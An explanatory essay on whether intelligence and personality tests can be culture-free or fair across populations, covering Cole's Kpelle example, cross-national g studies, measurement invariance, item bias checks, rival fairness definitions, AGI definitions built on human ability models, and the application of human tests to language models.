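Tests of abilities so simple that upbringing hardly affects them come close to being culture-free, but few people would call what they measure intelligence. On an expedition to the Torres Strait, north-east of Australia, W. H. R. Rivers tested such things as whether people could see a gap in a line, and found no impressive differences between the islanders and Englishmen. Galton had already failed to connect simple tests of this kind with any achievement that interested him. Wilhelm Wundt, who opened a psychological laboratory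 in Leipzig in 1879, believed that reasoning always depends on what a person's culture has taught, and that psychologists therefore couldn't study it by experiment.

### A Binet among the Kpelle

To support the fourth step, Cole imagines that Binet had been born among the Kpelle, the rice farmers of Liberia with whom Cole had worked. Like the real Binet, this West African Binet wants to find children who need extra teaching, so he starts with the nearest thing to a school. Kpelle children spend three or four years in a "bush school", where they live away from their villages under the direction of elders. They learn to build houses, track animals and shoot birds, and they pick up the group's lore from ceremonies, stories and riddles. (Outsiders know little about the rest, because the elders' secret societies forbid anyone to reveal it on pain of death.)

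He would leave out cutting brush and sowing rice, which everyone can do before bush school, and common words, which nobody needs to teach. He might include the names of leaves used in medicine, the building of houses, the group's history and laws, and riddles. For children training as specialists, he could add weaving a design or forging a hoe. Leaf names and riddles would be easy to turn into test items, because Kpelle children already play games with them.

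But the Kpelle would not find such a test very interesting. Cole once asked an acquaintance, an expert in Kpelle medicine and secret societies, whether a farmer could be clever. The acquaintance said that a farmer could be hardworking or lucky but not clever, because everyone knows how to farm. People called someone clever for the way he got others to help him, or for always winning arguments, knowing how to deal with strangers or knowing powerful medicine.

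Riddles matter for the same reason. Everybody knows some, and the skill is in using one to get your way. Cole retells a case that the researcher Bellman recorded, in which an elder told members of a secret society a long story about how he had become a high-ranking shaman. He followed it with a long riddle that had the same structure as the story, though it seemed to be about something else, and that reinforced the story's main point, that he stood above his fellow shamans. Custom obliged the listeners to agree with the riddle, and by doing so they partly agreed with the story.

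The West African Binet would probably struggle to turn this into a test item. He would need an audience of rival shamans who could not easily check the elder's past. He couldn't set the question either, because the elder made it up using what he knew about his listeners. Another elder, with a different past and different rivals, would have to make up another one. A standard test asks everyone the same questions, so it would have to leave out the ability that the Kpelle most associate with being clever.

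American children would do very badly on the items that remained. They would struggle even with those the Kpelle thought too easy for an eight-year-old, and more than one American with a doctorate has failed to learn the leaf names. American children know some riddles but don't use them to win arguments. If their parents demanded a culture-free version, the West African Binet would be unlikely to think of geometric figures, because the Kpelle drew little and had no means of drawing straight lines. He might ask children to name their relatives. Kpelle children learn genealogies and could name their father's mother's father, which few American children could do. Cole remarks that Americans would be outraged if their children's future incomes depended on a test like this.

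Kroupin and colleagues imagine a Himba psychologist who regards herding as a basic mental skill and finds that children in Boston manage a small herd very badly. She designs a herding video game for them, and they do much better because they don't have to handle live goats. But she is still testing a skill they will hardly ever need. Culture-fair tests can have the same weakness, since familiar material doesn't make the chosen skill any more important to the people taking the test.

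### What the argument leaves open

Cole's argument shows that test makers choose items according to what their society values, but not that people in different societies have no ability in common. Suppose one village tests fitness by rowing and another by climbing. The tests share no items, and each village does better on its own test, but a strong heart helps with both. Every step of Cole's argument is true of these villages. Neither test would compare the villages' fitness fairly, so Cole is right that such tests are cultural devices. His stronger claim, that culture-free intelligence is a contradiction in terms, would need a further reason to think that no shared ability helps people on different societies' intelligence tests, as a strong heart helps with rowing and climbing.

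The case of the shaman suggests that intelligence tests everywhere miss some of what people mean by intelligence. It is weaker evidence that the Kpelle have a different kind of intelligence, because an American senator who talks a rival into supporting a bill is also doing something that testers could not easily turn into a test item, and ordinary IQ tests leave it out too. Cole also relies mostly on one conversation for how the Kpelle use the word "clever".

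Cole's conversation with his acquaintance was about which accomplishments the Kpelle call clever. A knowledgeable Kpelle speaker is a good source on that, and a psychologist needs to know it when deciding what a test should measure. The psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham doubt that such conversations are evidence about intelligence at all. In a passage that Warne highlighted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019), they write that by the same logic, widespread belief in elves would be evidence that elves exist. That is a fair reply to someone who surveys the public to find out how minds work, but Cole's acquaintance was not proposing a theory of the mind.

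### One factor in 31 countries

Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, looked at test scores instead of opinions. If general intelligence (g) were only a Western idea, scores on different mental tests might not rise and fall together elsewhere. They collected 97 sets of scores from 52,340 people in 31 non-Western, non-industrialised countries. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of factors that could account for the correlations between tests. In 71 of the sets they found a single factor. In 23 of the other 26 they found several correlated factors, and one broader factor accounted for them. The first factor explained 45.9 per cent of the variation in scores on average, about as much as in Western samples.

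*A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports further evidence from Ecuador, where 217 adults took 11 tests and all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive.

Fradera (2018) reports in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal* that most of the tests were standard ones, although a few suited local conditions. A sceptic might therefore suspect that the result reflects the use of Western tests. But some of the scores came from researchers who doubt that g is important, and g emerged from these too, with three ambiguous exceptions. Warne considers this particularly strong evidence, since those researchers had the most reason to include tests that would break the pattern. The choice of tests does affect how strong g looks. It explained 86.3 per cent of the variation in one data set, but Warne points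 out that this set had only four tests, three of them written tests of verbal material.

The study is good evidence that scores on different mental tests correlate outside the West too. It is harder to say whether the same ability explains this everywhere. Fradera notes that finding one factor in each set of data doesn't prove that it is the same factor in all of them, though that is an obvious explanation.

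A general factor can appear where there is no general ability, as Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916. Suppose people's minds contain three unrelated processes, A, B and C. Each varies equally from person to person, and a test score is the sum of the two processes the test uses.

| Test | Processes it uses |
|---|---|
| Matrices | A and B |
| Vocabulary | B and C |
| Arithmetic | A and C |

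Any two of these tests share one of their two processes, so their scores correlate at 0.5. A factor analysis would find a single factor that accounts for half of the variation, which is close to Warne and Burningham's average. Yet no process is involved in all three tests, and people in this example don't differ in any general ability. If a test maker in another society chose three tasks that use processes D, E and F in the same pattern, that society would have its own general factor, equally strong but unrelated to the first.

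Real minds are unlikely to be as separate as this. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) defends a more realistic theory, in which many different tests draw on the same attention processes, along with more specialised ones, but no single process is necessary for every item. If this theory is right, the general factors in two societies would probably overlap a good deal without being identical. A general ability and overlapping processes can each produce correlations between tests, so the correlations alone can't show whether people have a general ability or only overlapping processes. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that on the overlap theory the correlations would disappear if each test measured just one thing, but psychologists don't seem able to make such tests.

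Giving the same people both kinds of test would help. If Western test scores were high among the Kpelle adults who know the most leaves, use riddles best and get their neighbours to help them, that would be much better evidence for a shared ability. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, Cole would have a stronger case.

We also don't know how much g matters outside the West. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes g as one of the best predictors of performance at school and work. But in Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence*, Warne says only that the study makes it possible to investigate whether g predicts such things in non-Western cultures.

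There is a little evidence on whether tests of executive function predict anything among children in rural Bolivia and Namibia. *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts* (Niebaum, 2026) reanalysed Kroupin and colleagues' data and found that schoolchildren in these groups who did better on the tests also tended to do better at maths and reading. After Niebaum allowed for years of schooling, 17 of 18 associations were still positive, but only six were statistically significant. So a test that is a poor way to compare British and Bolivian children can still be informative about differences among Bolivian children.

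In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) answer that card sorting and school maths may both require the culturally specific skill of handling arbitrary rules. They now accept, as Niebaum does, that executive function can be partly universal and partly specific to a culture. They suggest choosing tests by the demands people face or will face. A Himba child who spends her days herding may do badly on a test of school-like tasks, but the result is still worth knowing if she is about to start school.

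Warne and Burningham also concede more to Cole than the title of their study suggests. They write that the study does not show which societies have more general ability, and that anyone doing cross-cultural research on intelligence needs culturally appropriate tests. Warne accepts that intelligence can look different from one culture to another. Both sides therefore reject taking a test made in Paris to Liberia and ranking people by their scores. They still disagree about whether the same ability underlies these differences.

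### Description and praise

Philosophers use the term "thick concept" for a concept that both describes something and judges it. If we call someone open-minded, we describe how they respond to new evidence, and we also approve of it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is a thick concept, which would explain why people who agree about all the test scores can still disagree about who is intelligent.

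Warne and Burningham avoid the word "intelligence" and study g, which has a statistical definition. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this helps only with the most general level of ability, since researchers still have to decide how to divide up and name narrower abilities. Values also affect how researchers validate a test. They usually show that it predicts education, occupation or health, which they choose because people care about them.

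The findings are still matters of fact. We may ask whether g predicts a long life only because we value long lives, but our values don't change the answer. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li agree that once researchers have chosen their tasks and standards, only the evidence should decide the result. They want people who make AI benchmarks to be open about those choices.

Choosing tasks for a benchmark involves a judgment about what matters. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, averages scores on eight tasks to measure progress towards general-purpose understanding of English. HELM, a later benchmark, openly selects tasks for their importance to society and includes the detection of toxic language. Leaving toxicity out of SuperGLUE was also a choice, though a reader who sees only the average may not notice it. HELM's approach has its own difficulty, because someone has to decide what counts as toxic,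 and people disagree about that as they do about "harm".

Benchmark makers also choose a standard of validity. Often they only check whether a model does well on new examples from the same dataset it was trained on. If they want to know whether the score predicts performance on other work, they have to decide which work matters. A benchmark written in American English might accurately predict how well a model will serve people in Ohio but not people in Lagos, so its validity depends partly on whose needs the developer has in mind.

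The third problem is path dependence, in which early choices become hard to reverse because later ones build on them. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low test scores, they may fall further behind, and the test will seem to have predicted it. Something similar can happen when developers invest in the kinds of model that do well on popular benchmarks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite a finding that seven of eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involved matching sequences. They ask how much this helped the transformer, the design behind most language models, displace other designs.

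Nobody can answer that without spending similar sums on the rivals. But language models have since proved useful for many things that GLUE didn't test, such as programming, so the benchmark probably isn't the main reason for their success. The school example has better support, because a child's score can directly affect how the child is taught.

### Defining AGI by human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues complain that people keep changing the meaning of AGI as machines master more tasks. They propose defining it as an AI that is at least as good as a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which combines Cattell and Horn's work on fluid and crystallized intelligence with that of the psychologist John Carroll. The model has g at the top, broad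 abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

Their reasons are sensible. Humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. The model of human abilities is based on more than a century of factor analysis, and nearly all major one-on-one intelligence tests have followed it since about 2000. Testing abilities separately also makes it harder for a strength to hide a weakness. For example, an AI model that cannot store new memories may seem to remember a project because somebody pastes the whole record into its prompt each time.

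Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of ten points. These are their scores for two models that are now well out of date:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
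| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A benchmark made up of exam questions would not have revealed the zeros for storing memories. The totals also depend heavily on the weights. GPT-5 would score 90 per cent if only the first four abilities counted. Someone who wanted an assistant that learns on the job might give half the weight to storing memories and divide the rest equally, which would lower the score to 32 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the separate scores along with the total.

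They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI (2025)* proposes accounting for how consistently a system performs across the abilities, since people with an extreme deficiency in one usually have trouble functioning. An extreme version would multiply the ten scores together, giving GPT-5 a total of zero.

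The Kpelle expert would probably find the list odd. Only two points out of 100 are specifically for understanding what other people think, and the example asks whether Mary, who picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, is likely to know that they are mouldy. Hendrycks and colleagues count some social skills under other headings, such as recognising facial expressions under vision. But the closest test of getting other people to do what you want asks for a list of ways to get a reluctant child to go to school, and many parents could write an excellent list and still fail to get the child to go.

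Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical abilities, saying they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution (2026)* lists 16 broad abilities from the research behind the model, including smell, touch and movement. Leaving these out is reasonable for a chatbot, but a Kpelle weaver might not separate them so neatly from the mind.

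Some of the knowledge questions are about the Congress of Vienna, Greek sculpture and the name of the president of the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are specific to English and "not culturally agnostic". This would be a serious fault in a culture-free test, but they don't claim to have made one. They take a well-educated adult as their standard, roughly as Binet took the schools of Paris as his. The result is useful for finding out whether a machine can do what educated English speakers do. It is less convincing as a definition of general intelligence, because someone designing a test in West Africa would have a different educated adult in mind. Chollet would also object that the definition gives credit for knowledge, which he counts as a head start.

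The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model describes how abilities vary among people. Conway and colleagues call it an excellent model of how those abilities are correlated, but "not a psychological theory", so it doesn't describe what happens in a mind that is solving a problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* notes that research on people cannot show whether an adapted test measures the same property in a machine. For example, one working-memory item gives a short list of words, some of them nonsense, and asks for the nonsense words in alphabetical order. A person has to hold the words in mind while sorting them. GPT-4, which got full marks for working memory with text, had the list in its prompt the whole time, which is like letting a person look at a written list while sorting.

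## When test scores can be compared across populations

A person who sorts nonsense words from memory and a model that can reread the list may get the same score for doing different things. Comparisons between groups of people can go wrong in a similar way. Psychologists' condition for a fair comparison is measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the construct being measured have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A comparison between people and a model would need to meet this condition too.

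A test can be invariant even when the groups have different averages. Dutch adults are taller on average than Japanese adults, but a tape measure is fair to both because a Dutch person and a Japanese person of equal height get the same reading. If someone measured the Dutch in shoes and the Japanese barefoot, the shoes would account for part of the gap. Nobody can check for a similar bias in a reasoning test just by looking.

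### Equal ability, unequal scores

Psychologists usually study invariance with a simple model of a test score:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The loading is how much the score rises with each extra point of ability. The intercept is the score the model predicts for someone at the zero point of the ability scale. Error covers luck and any skill that only this test requires. If a test is invariant, the loading, the intercept and the spread of the errors are the same in both groups.

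Suppose two groups both have an average ability of 5 and take a vocabulary test with a loading of 2. The intercept is 20 in the first group but 14 in the second, because the test uses words that people in the second group seldom hear. Errors average out, so the first group's mean score is 20 + 2 × 5 = 30, and the second group's is 14 + 2 × 5 = 24. The six-point gap comes entirely from the difference in intercepts.

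If the loadings differed instead, the bias would depend on ability. Suppose the intercept is 20 in both groups, and the loading is 2 in the first group and 1 in the second. A person of ability 2 in the second group would score two points lower than an equally able person in the first, and a person of ability 8 would score eight points lower.

A psychologist who saw only the averages of 30 and 24 could not tell whether the second group was less able or the test was biased. Giving both groups several tests helps. The next table adds an arithmetic test and a matrix test and shows how far the second group's average would fall below the first group's in three situations.

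| Test | Loading | Ability is 2 points lower | Only the vocabulary intercept is lower | Every intercept is lower by twice its loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Matrices | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Psychologists can estimate the loadings from how strongly the tests correlate within each group. A real difference in ability produces gaps in proportion to the loadings, so a large gap on vocabulary and none on the other tests may mean the vocabulary test is biased.

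But when every intercept is lower in proportion to its loading, the score gaps are the same as those from a real difference in ability. If each intercept falls by c times its loading, the score becomes intercept + loading × (ability − c) + error, which is the score of someone whose ability is lower by c. No analysis of these scores alone could distinguish lower intercepts from lower ability. Unfamiliarity with tests might have roughly this effect if it made every test harder, especially those that need the most reasoning.

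### Seven IQ points

Researchers often miss bias in a few intercepts because they do not look for it. *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* (Wicherts and Dolan, 2010) reports that only 27 of the 110 invariance studies published in psychology journals in 2005 compared the intercepts. Many of the others declared a test invariant because the loadings were equal.

Wicherts and Dolan show the problems this can cause with the RAKIT, a Dutch children's intelligence test with 12 subtests. Earlier researchers had examined its individual questions, its loadings and how well it predicted school marks, and judged it highly valid for the children of immigrants. Wicherts and Dolan reanalysed the scores of 131 seven-year-olds of Turkish or Moroccan descent and 196 from the Dutch majority, this time comparing the intercepts.

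Three subtests underrated the minority children. One was a vocabulary test called Verbal Meaning. Results on the other subtests of the same broad ability suggested that the groups differed by 5.83 points in that ability. With a loading of 0.735, this should have produced a gap of about 4.3 points on Verbal Meaning, but the actual gap was 11.2. The remaining 6.9 points were a difference in intercepts. Together, the three subtests lowered the minority children's total by 13.8 points, or about 7 IQ points. The Dutch education ministry used cut-offs such as 70 or 85 to choose children for special education, so a difference of that size could put a child in the wrong school.

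The figure of 7 points assumes that the other nine subtests were fair. If they also underrated the minority children in proportion to their loadings, the true bias was larger and this method could not have detected it. Only two subtests measured memory, and the gap was large on one and small on the other although their loadings were similar. The statistics could not show which one was biased, so Wicherts and Dolan relied on common sense. They blamed the one that asked children to learn names from Dutch fairy tales, which seems right.

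Whether a lower intercept counts as bias also depends on the purpose of the test. A teacher who wants to know how many Dutch words a child understands can use the Verbal Meaning score as it is, but the same score is misleading when it counts toward an IQ score.

### How testers look for unfair questions

Testers can apply the same idea to single questions. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another at the same estimated ability. One simple check is to compare pupils with the same total score. If 80 per cent of the boys who scored 30 out of 40 got question 12 right, but only 55 per cent of the girls with that score did, testers should review the question, though they may decide to keep it. A question on fractions might show DIF because one group's schools teach fractions later, and an examiner testing whether pupils understand fractions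 would have no reason to drop it.

Using the total score is a problem because it comes from the same questions the tester is checking. Wallin and Huang (2026) illustrate this in *Differential Item Functioning* with a five-question test. The first three questions work the same way in two groups. The fourth and fifth are easier for the second group, by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. An advantage of 0.8 raises an even chance of a right answer to about 69 per cent.

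Suppose a tester wrongly assumes that the fifth question is fair and uses it as an anchor, meaning a question that puts both groups on a common scale. The second group now seems more able by 0.8. The three fair questions each seem biased against it by 0.8, and the fourth by 0.2. This description is wrong about every question, but it predicts exactly the same answers as the true one, so more data would not reveal the mistake.

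A tester who doesn't know which questions are fair therefore has to make an assumption. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) states that most methods that don't require questions already known to be fair assume, openly or not, that only a few questions are biased. In the five-question example, this assumption gives the right answer because three of the five are fair. If four of the questions were easier for the second group by 0.8, the same assumption would lead the tester to identify the one fair question as biased.

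Chen and colleagues think the assumption suits educational tests, where an exam board expects to find a few bad questions and rewrite or drop them. It is much less suitable for a test whose whole format may be unfamiliar. If Gonthier is right that habits such as scanning a grid in rows and naming shapes help with most matrix puzzles, then most of Raven's items could be harder for people without those habits. Wallin and Huang list bias that is widespread, or mostly in one direction, among the unsolved statistical problems. Such bias is unlikely to be exactly proportional to the loadings, so a few items would probably stand out, but most of the bias could pass for a difference in ability.

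Small biases also add up. If every question on an 80-item test were three percentage points harder for one group, a tester might not flag any of them, but the group would still lose 2.4 points on average.

### Matrices in China and Britain

A recent comparison shows that a clean DIF check can settle little. In *Task Engagement in Matrix Reasoning Performance*, Wang, Kalaivanan and colleagues (2026) gave 80 matrix puzzles online to 458 people in China and Britain. Most were graduates, and their average age was about 23. Each puzzle had four possible answers and a 30-second limit. They found DIF in seven puzzles. Chance alone would flag about one of the 80 at the threshold they used, so some of these differences are probably real, but seven is not many.

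The Chinese participants got 72 per cent of the puzzles right and the British participants 57 per cent. On the puzzles they solved, the Chinese took 11.4 seconds on average and the British 8.6.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the difficulty of each puzzle separately for each country, and almost every puzzle was easier for the Chinese test-takers. A difference in reasoning ability would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that made the whole test easier for one group, such as trying harder or having done more puzzles of this kind. The DIF check identified puzzles that departed from the general pattern but could not explain the pattern itself.

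Wang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese participants were more willing to keep working on hard puzzles, perhaps because Chinese education puts more weight on effort. They present these ideas as hypotheses and did not measure persistence, motivation or previous experience with such tests. In both countries, people who took longer also got more right, with correlations of about 0.6, which gives the hypotheses some support. But time cannot be the whole explanation, because the Chinese participants also did better than British participants who took equally long.

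The British score may also be unusually low. In an earlier study, British adults got 69 per cent right on puzzles from the same collection, working at about the same speed. Those adults had eight minutes to do as many puzzles as they could, whereas the new participants did all 80 as the fifth of nine tasks in a session of about 70 minutes. The 12-point gap between the two British averages is nearly as large as the gap between the Chinese and British averages in the new study, so recruitment and tiredness could affect scores a great deal.

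Having few flagged questions is not enough to show that a test measures real differences in ability. If it were, results from an online convenience sample would show that British graduates reason much worse than Chinese ones. Most people would want better evidence before believing that, and they should be equally careful when the lower scores come from Africa.

There are more direct reasons to doubt scores on Raven's matrices in Africa. Gonthier summarises a review of the test's use there by Wicherts and other colleagues. In African samples, the matrices loaded less strongly on g than in Western samples and agreed less well with other tests of the same ability. The scores also seemed to depend on more than one ability, and there was little support for invariance overall. A Raven's score is therefore weaker evidence of how well someone reasons in these populations, and the gap between African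 and Western averages does not measure a difference in ability. However, we can't tell from the review's findings how large the bias is or whether the averages would be equal without it.

### Fair measurement and equal prediction

Colleges and employers often care less about what a test measures than about how well it predicts results. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in American education and hiring, testers began to define bias in terms of these predictions. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) credits T. Anne Cleary with the first quantitative definition. Under her definition, a test is biased with respect to a group if a formula used to predict everyone's results from their scores consistently predicts results that are too high or too low for that group.

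In 1968 Cleary applied the definition to the SAT, the American college entrance test. She compared the scores of black and white students at three institutions with their college marks and found little sign of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher marks for black students than they went on to get.

Olivera Aguilar (2010), in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors*, notes that measuring everyone fairly and predicting equally well for everyone go together only under certain conditions, although people used to assume that a test that did the first would also do the second.

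An example shows why. Suppose that average ability is 100 in Group A and 90 in Group B, that the test is perfectly invariant, and that college marks depend only on ability and luck. Within each group, 80 per cent of the variation in scores comes from ability and the rest from error. Someone who scores well above their group's average has probably been a little lucky, so the best estimate of their ability is closer to the average:

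estimated ability = group's average ability + 0.8 × (score − group's average score)

Two students score 100 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. One is from Group A, where the average score is 100, and the other is from Group B, where it is 90. Their estimated true scores are 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 100 and 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 98. Students from Group B will therefore get slightly lower college marks, on average, than students from Group A with the same test score. A college that predicts marks with one formula for everybody will expect too much of students from Group B. By Cleary's definition, the test is biased in favour of Group B, although it measures both groups equally well.

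Now suppose the test underrates everyone in Group B by 2.5 points. The group's average score falls to 87.5, and the estimate for a member with a score of 100 becomes 90 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 100. Equal scores now predict equal marks, so Cleary's method would detect no bias, even though the test is unfair to everyone in Group B.

The conflict would disappear if the groups had the same average ability or if the test had no error. The psychologist Roger Millsap worked out general results of this kind in the 1990s. *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) contains two of his theorems on when predictions can differ even though measurement is invariant. Millsap and Meredith had already concluded, in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* (1992), that studies that use only observed scores cannot in general show whether a test is biased. Wicherts and Millsap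 (2009) state one consequence in their title, *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias*.

The SAT may be a real case of the conflict. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) used data from 176 American colleges to compare students who had the same level of a common factor behind their SAT scores and school marks. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on the maths test than white students at the same level, and invariance failed in 74.5 per cent of the comparisons. So the SAT might overpredict black students' marks and also underrate them in maths.

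As with Dutch vocabulary, this may be bias or a real difference in one skill. If the black students had worse maths teaching, a lower maths score could accurately measure their maths and still underrate their general ability. Culpepper and colleagues also found that nearly a quarter of the significant differences in prediction stopped being significant once they allowed for error in the scores. This fits the example above, where error in the test caused the difference. However, an estimate can also lose significance by becoming less precise.

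### Jensen's defence of the tests

The best-known defence of intelligence tests against the charge of bias relies heavily on prediction. In *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980), the psychologist Arthur Jensen asked whether the tests work in the same way for all English-speaking people born in the United States, and concluded that they do. He set aside the question of why black Americans scored about 15 points lower on average than white Americans.

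Jensen pointed out that the tests predicted success at school, at work and in the armed forces for both groups. This is good evidence against the claim that the scores are meaningless for black Americans. It also limits how large the bias could be. In the example with equal predictions, the groups' average scores differed by 12.5 points, 10 from ability and 2.5 from bias. If the whole gap had been bias, members of Group B would have got better marks than the common formula predicted.

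That reasoning requires the marks to be fair. If bad teaching or prejudice lowers a group's marks as well as its test scores, a biased test will predict the biased marks quite accurately. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that something like this may be true of the SAT, which could be biased but less so than college marks. In this argument, "ability" means current ability, including the effects of schooling and upbringing, so equal prediction is not evidence that a gap is genetic.

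Equal prediction across groups does not establish invariance either. The RAKIT had shown only slight group differences in predicting school marks, but Wicherts and Dolan found that it underrated Turkish and Moroccan children by about 7 IQ points.

Jensen also argued that the questions had the same order of difficulty for both groups. This is useful evidence against item bias, because a question about something that only white children knew would rank differently for the two groups. But the order would stay the same if every question became harder for one group, and DIF checks also tend to miss this kind of bias.

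A third argument was that black Americans did slightly better on verbal tests than on nonverbal ones. Jensen was right that unfamiliar words could not then be the main reason for the gap. He also inferred that the tests do not depend on white culture, but that follows only if a test without words depends less on culture. There is reason to doubt that, because Statucka and Cohn found that immigrant patients in Toronto did worse than others on matrices but not on remembering words.

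Lorrie Shepard, a critic of the book, accepted that bias could not explain away the difference in scores between black and white Americans, but thought Jensen's evidence did not show that the tests were unbiased. Her view seems about right. Jensen's conclusion also covers only people who were born in the United States and speak English, so it does not support comparing Americans with Ugandans.

### Rival definitions of fairness

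Cleary's definition soon had competitors. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply to a college, and that 60 of those in Group A and 30 of those in Group B would succeed there. The college uses a test that passes 80 per cent of the people who would succeed and 20 per cent of those who would not, in both groups. It therefore admits 56 people from Group A and 38 from Group B. The table applies three definitions from the early 1970s to this college. (Nancy Cole is a different person from Michael Cole, who worked with the Kpelle.)

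| Definition | What should be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy Cole, 1973 | Share of capable applicants who get in | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Linn, 1973 | Share of those admitted who succeed | 48 of 56 (86%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Thorndike, 1971 | Number admitted for each capable applicant | 0.93 | 1.27 |

The college is fair by Cole's definition and unfair by the other two. It could raise the pass mark for Group B until the same share of admitted students succeeded in both groups, but then it would reject more of Group B's capable applicants and no longer meet Cole's definition. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that Cleary's definition and Thorndike's can both hold only if the test predicts perfectly or if success has nothing to do with group membership.

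No statistic can settle which definition is right, because the definitions serve different aims. A college that wants as few failures as possible will care about Linn's figure, while an applicant who would do well there will care about Cole's. Several of the researchers made this point at the time. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that a leading journal devoted a whole issue to the subject in 1976, and that work on such definitions almost stopped afterward. Cole wrote decades later that the work had produced no generally agreed method.

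In 1981 the United States Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank each applicant's test scores only against those of others in the same ethnic group. This removed the average differences between groups from the rankings, whether or not those differences came from bias. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

The definitions and the conflict between them reappeared when computer scientists began to worry about algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole. Cole's definition became "equality of opportunity" in 2016, and Linn's became "predictive parity". Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, cite a 2017 proof that several common measures cannot all be satisfied when the groups have different rates of the outcome.

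This is much the same conflict as the one between invariance and equal prediction. Cole's rule requires people with the same outcome to get the same decision, as invariance requires people of the same ability to get the same scores. Linn's rule is closer to Cleary's, because it requires people who have passed to do equally well afterwards. But a lender eventually finds out who repaid a loan, whereas nobody observes ability directly. An algorithm can satisfy any of the newer rules even if nobody has asked what its score measures.

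Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to differential item functioning (DIF) in machine learning. They suggested that a lender could compare people from different groups whom its model considers equally likely to repay, and check whether a single input, such as income, differs between the groups. This would help trace the source of a difference, as DIF helps an examiner find a badly worded question.

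Madaio and colleagues think such checks still start too late. Older American entrance tests included questions that assumed knowledge of polo and regattas, and test makers learned to find and remove those questions. Madaio and colleagues believe the test makers spent much less effort asking who had decided what "ability" meant, or whether students wanted anyone to predict it.

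## Human intelligence and personality tests given to language models

Researchers have given language models IQ tests, college entrance exams and personality questionnaires, and often compare their scores with people's. This raises a problem that the test makers who took polo out of American entrance tests didn't face, because they could assume that every candidate was human. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to models to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean that it had died.

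Their main example is the personality questionnaire, which usually measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its makers start from a theory of how people differ, write questions that should reflect each trait, try them on a sample of people, and keep the ones that people answer in the expected pattern. One such test was made for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and its scores are meaningful because of what its makers learned about that population.

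Human personality tests were validated on people, and a language model doesn't belong to that population. Sühr and colleagues call this population mismatch. Nobody knows whether the questions relate to the traits in the same way for a model. They also describe a construct mismatch. Psychologists derived the Big Five from the behaviour of people, who have bodies and social lives, so the traits themselves may not exist in a model. Sühr and colleagues therefore call reading a model's score as a human trait an "ontological error".

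Population mismatch is much the same problem as using Binet's Paris norms in Moscow. Construct mismatch is a deeper problem than any the older testers faced, since nobody doubted that children in Moscow could reason. But the phrase "ontological error" claims slightly more than the argument supports, because the lack of a validated test for models means we don't know what their scores mean, not that they have no personality. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove models lack one. Researchers can, however, check for measurement invariance and see whether a model's answers depend on the supposed trait as people's do.

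### A human-looking profile from one repeated answer

Many personality questionnaires include reverse-scored statements. For example, agreeing with "I am talkative" raises a person's extraversion score, while agreeing with the reversed statement "I am quiet" lowers it. On a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), the tester subtracts the answer to each reversed statement from 6, then averages the scores. The table shows how this works for these two statements.

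| Test-taker | "I am talkative" | "I am quiet" | Extraversion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing person | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Person in the middle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model that always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

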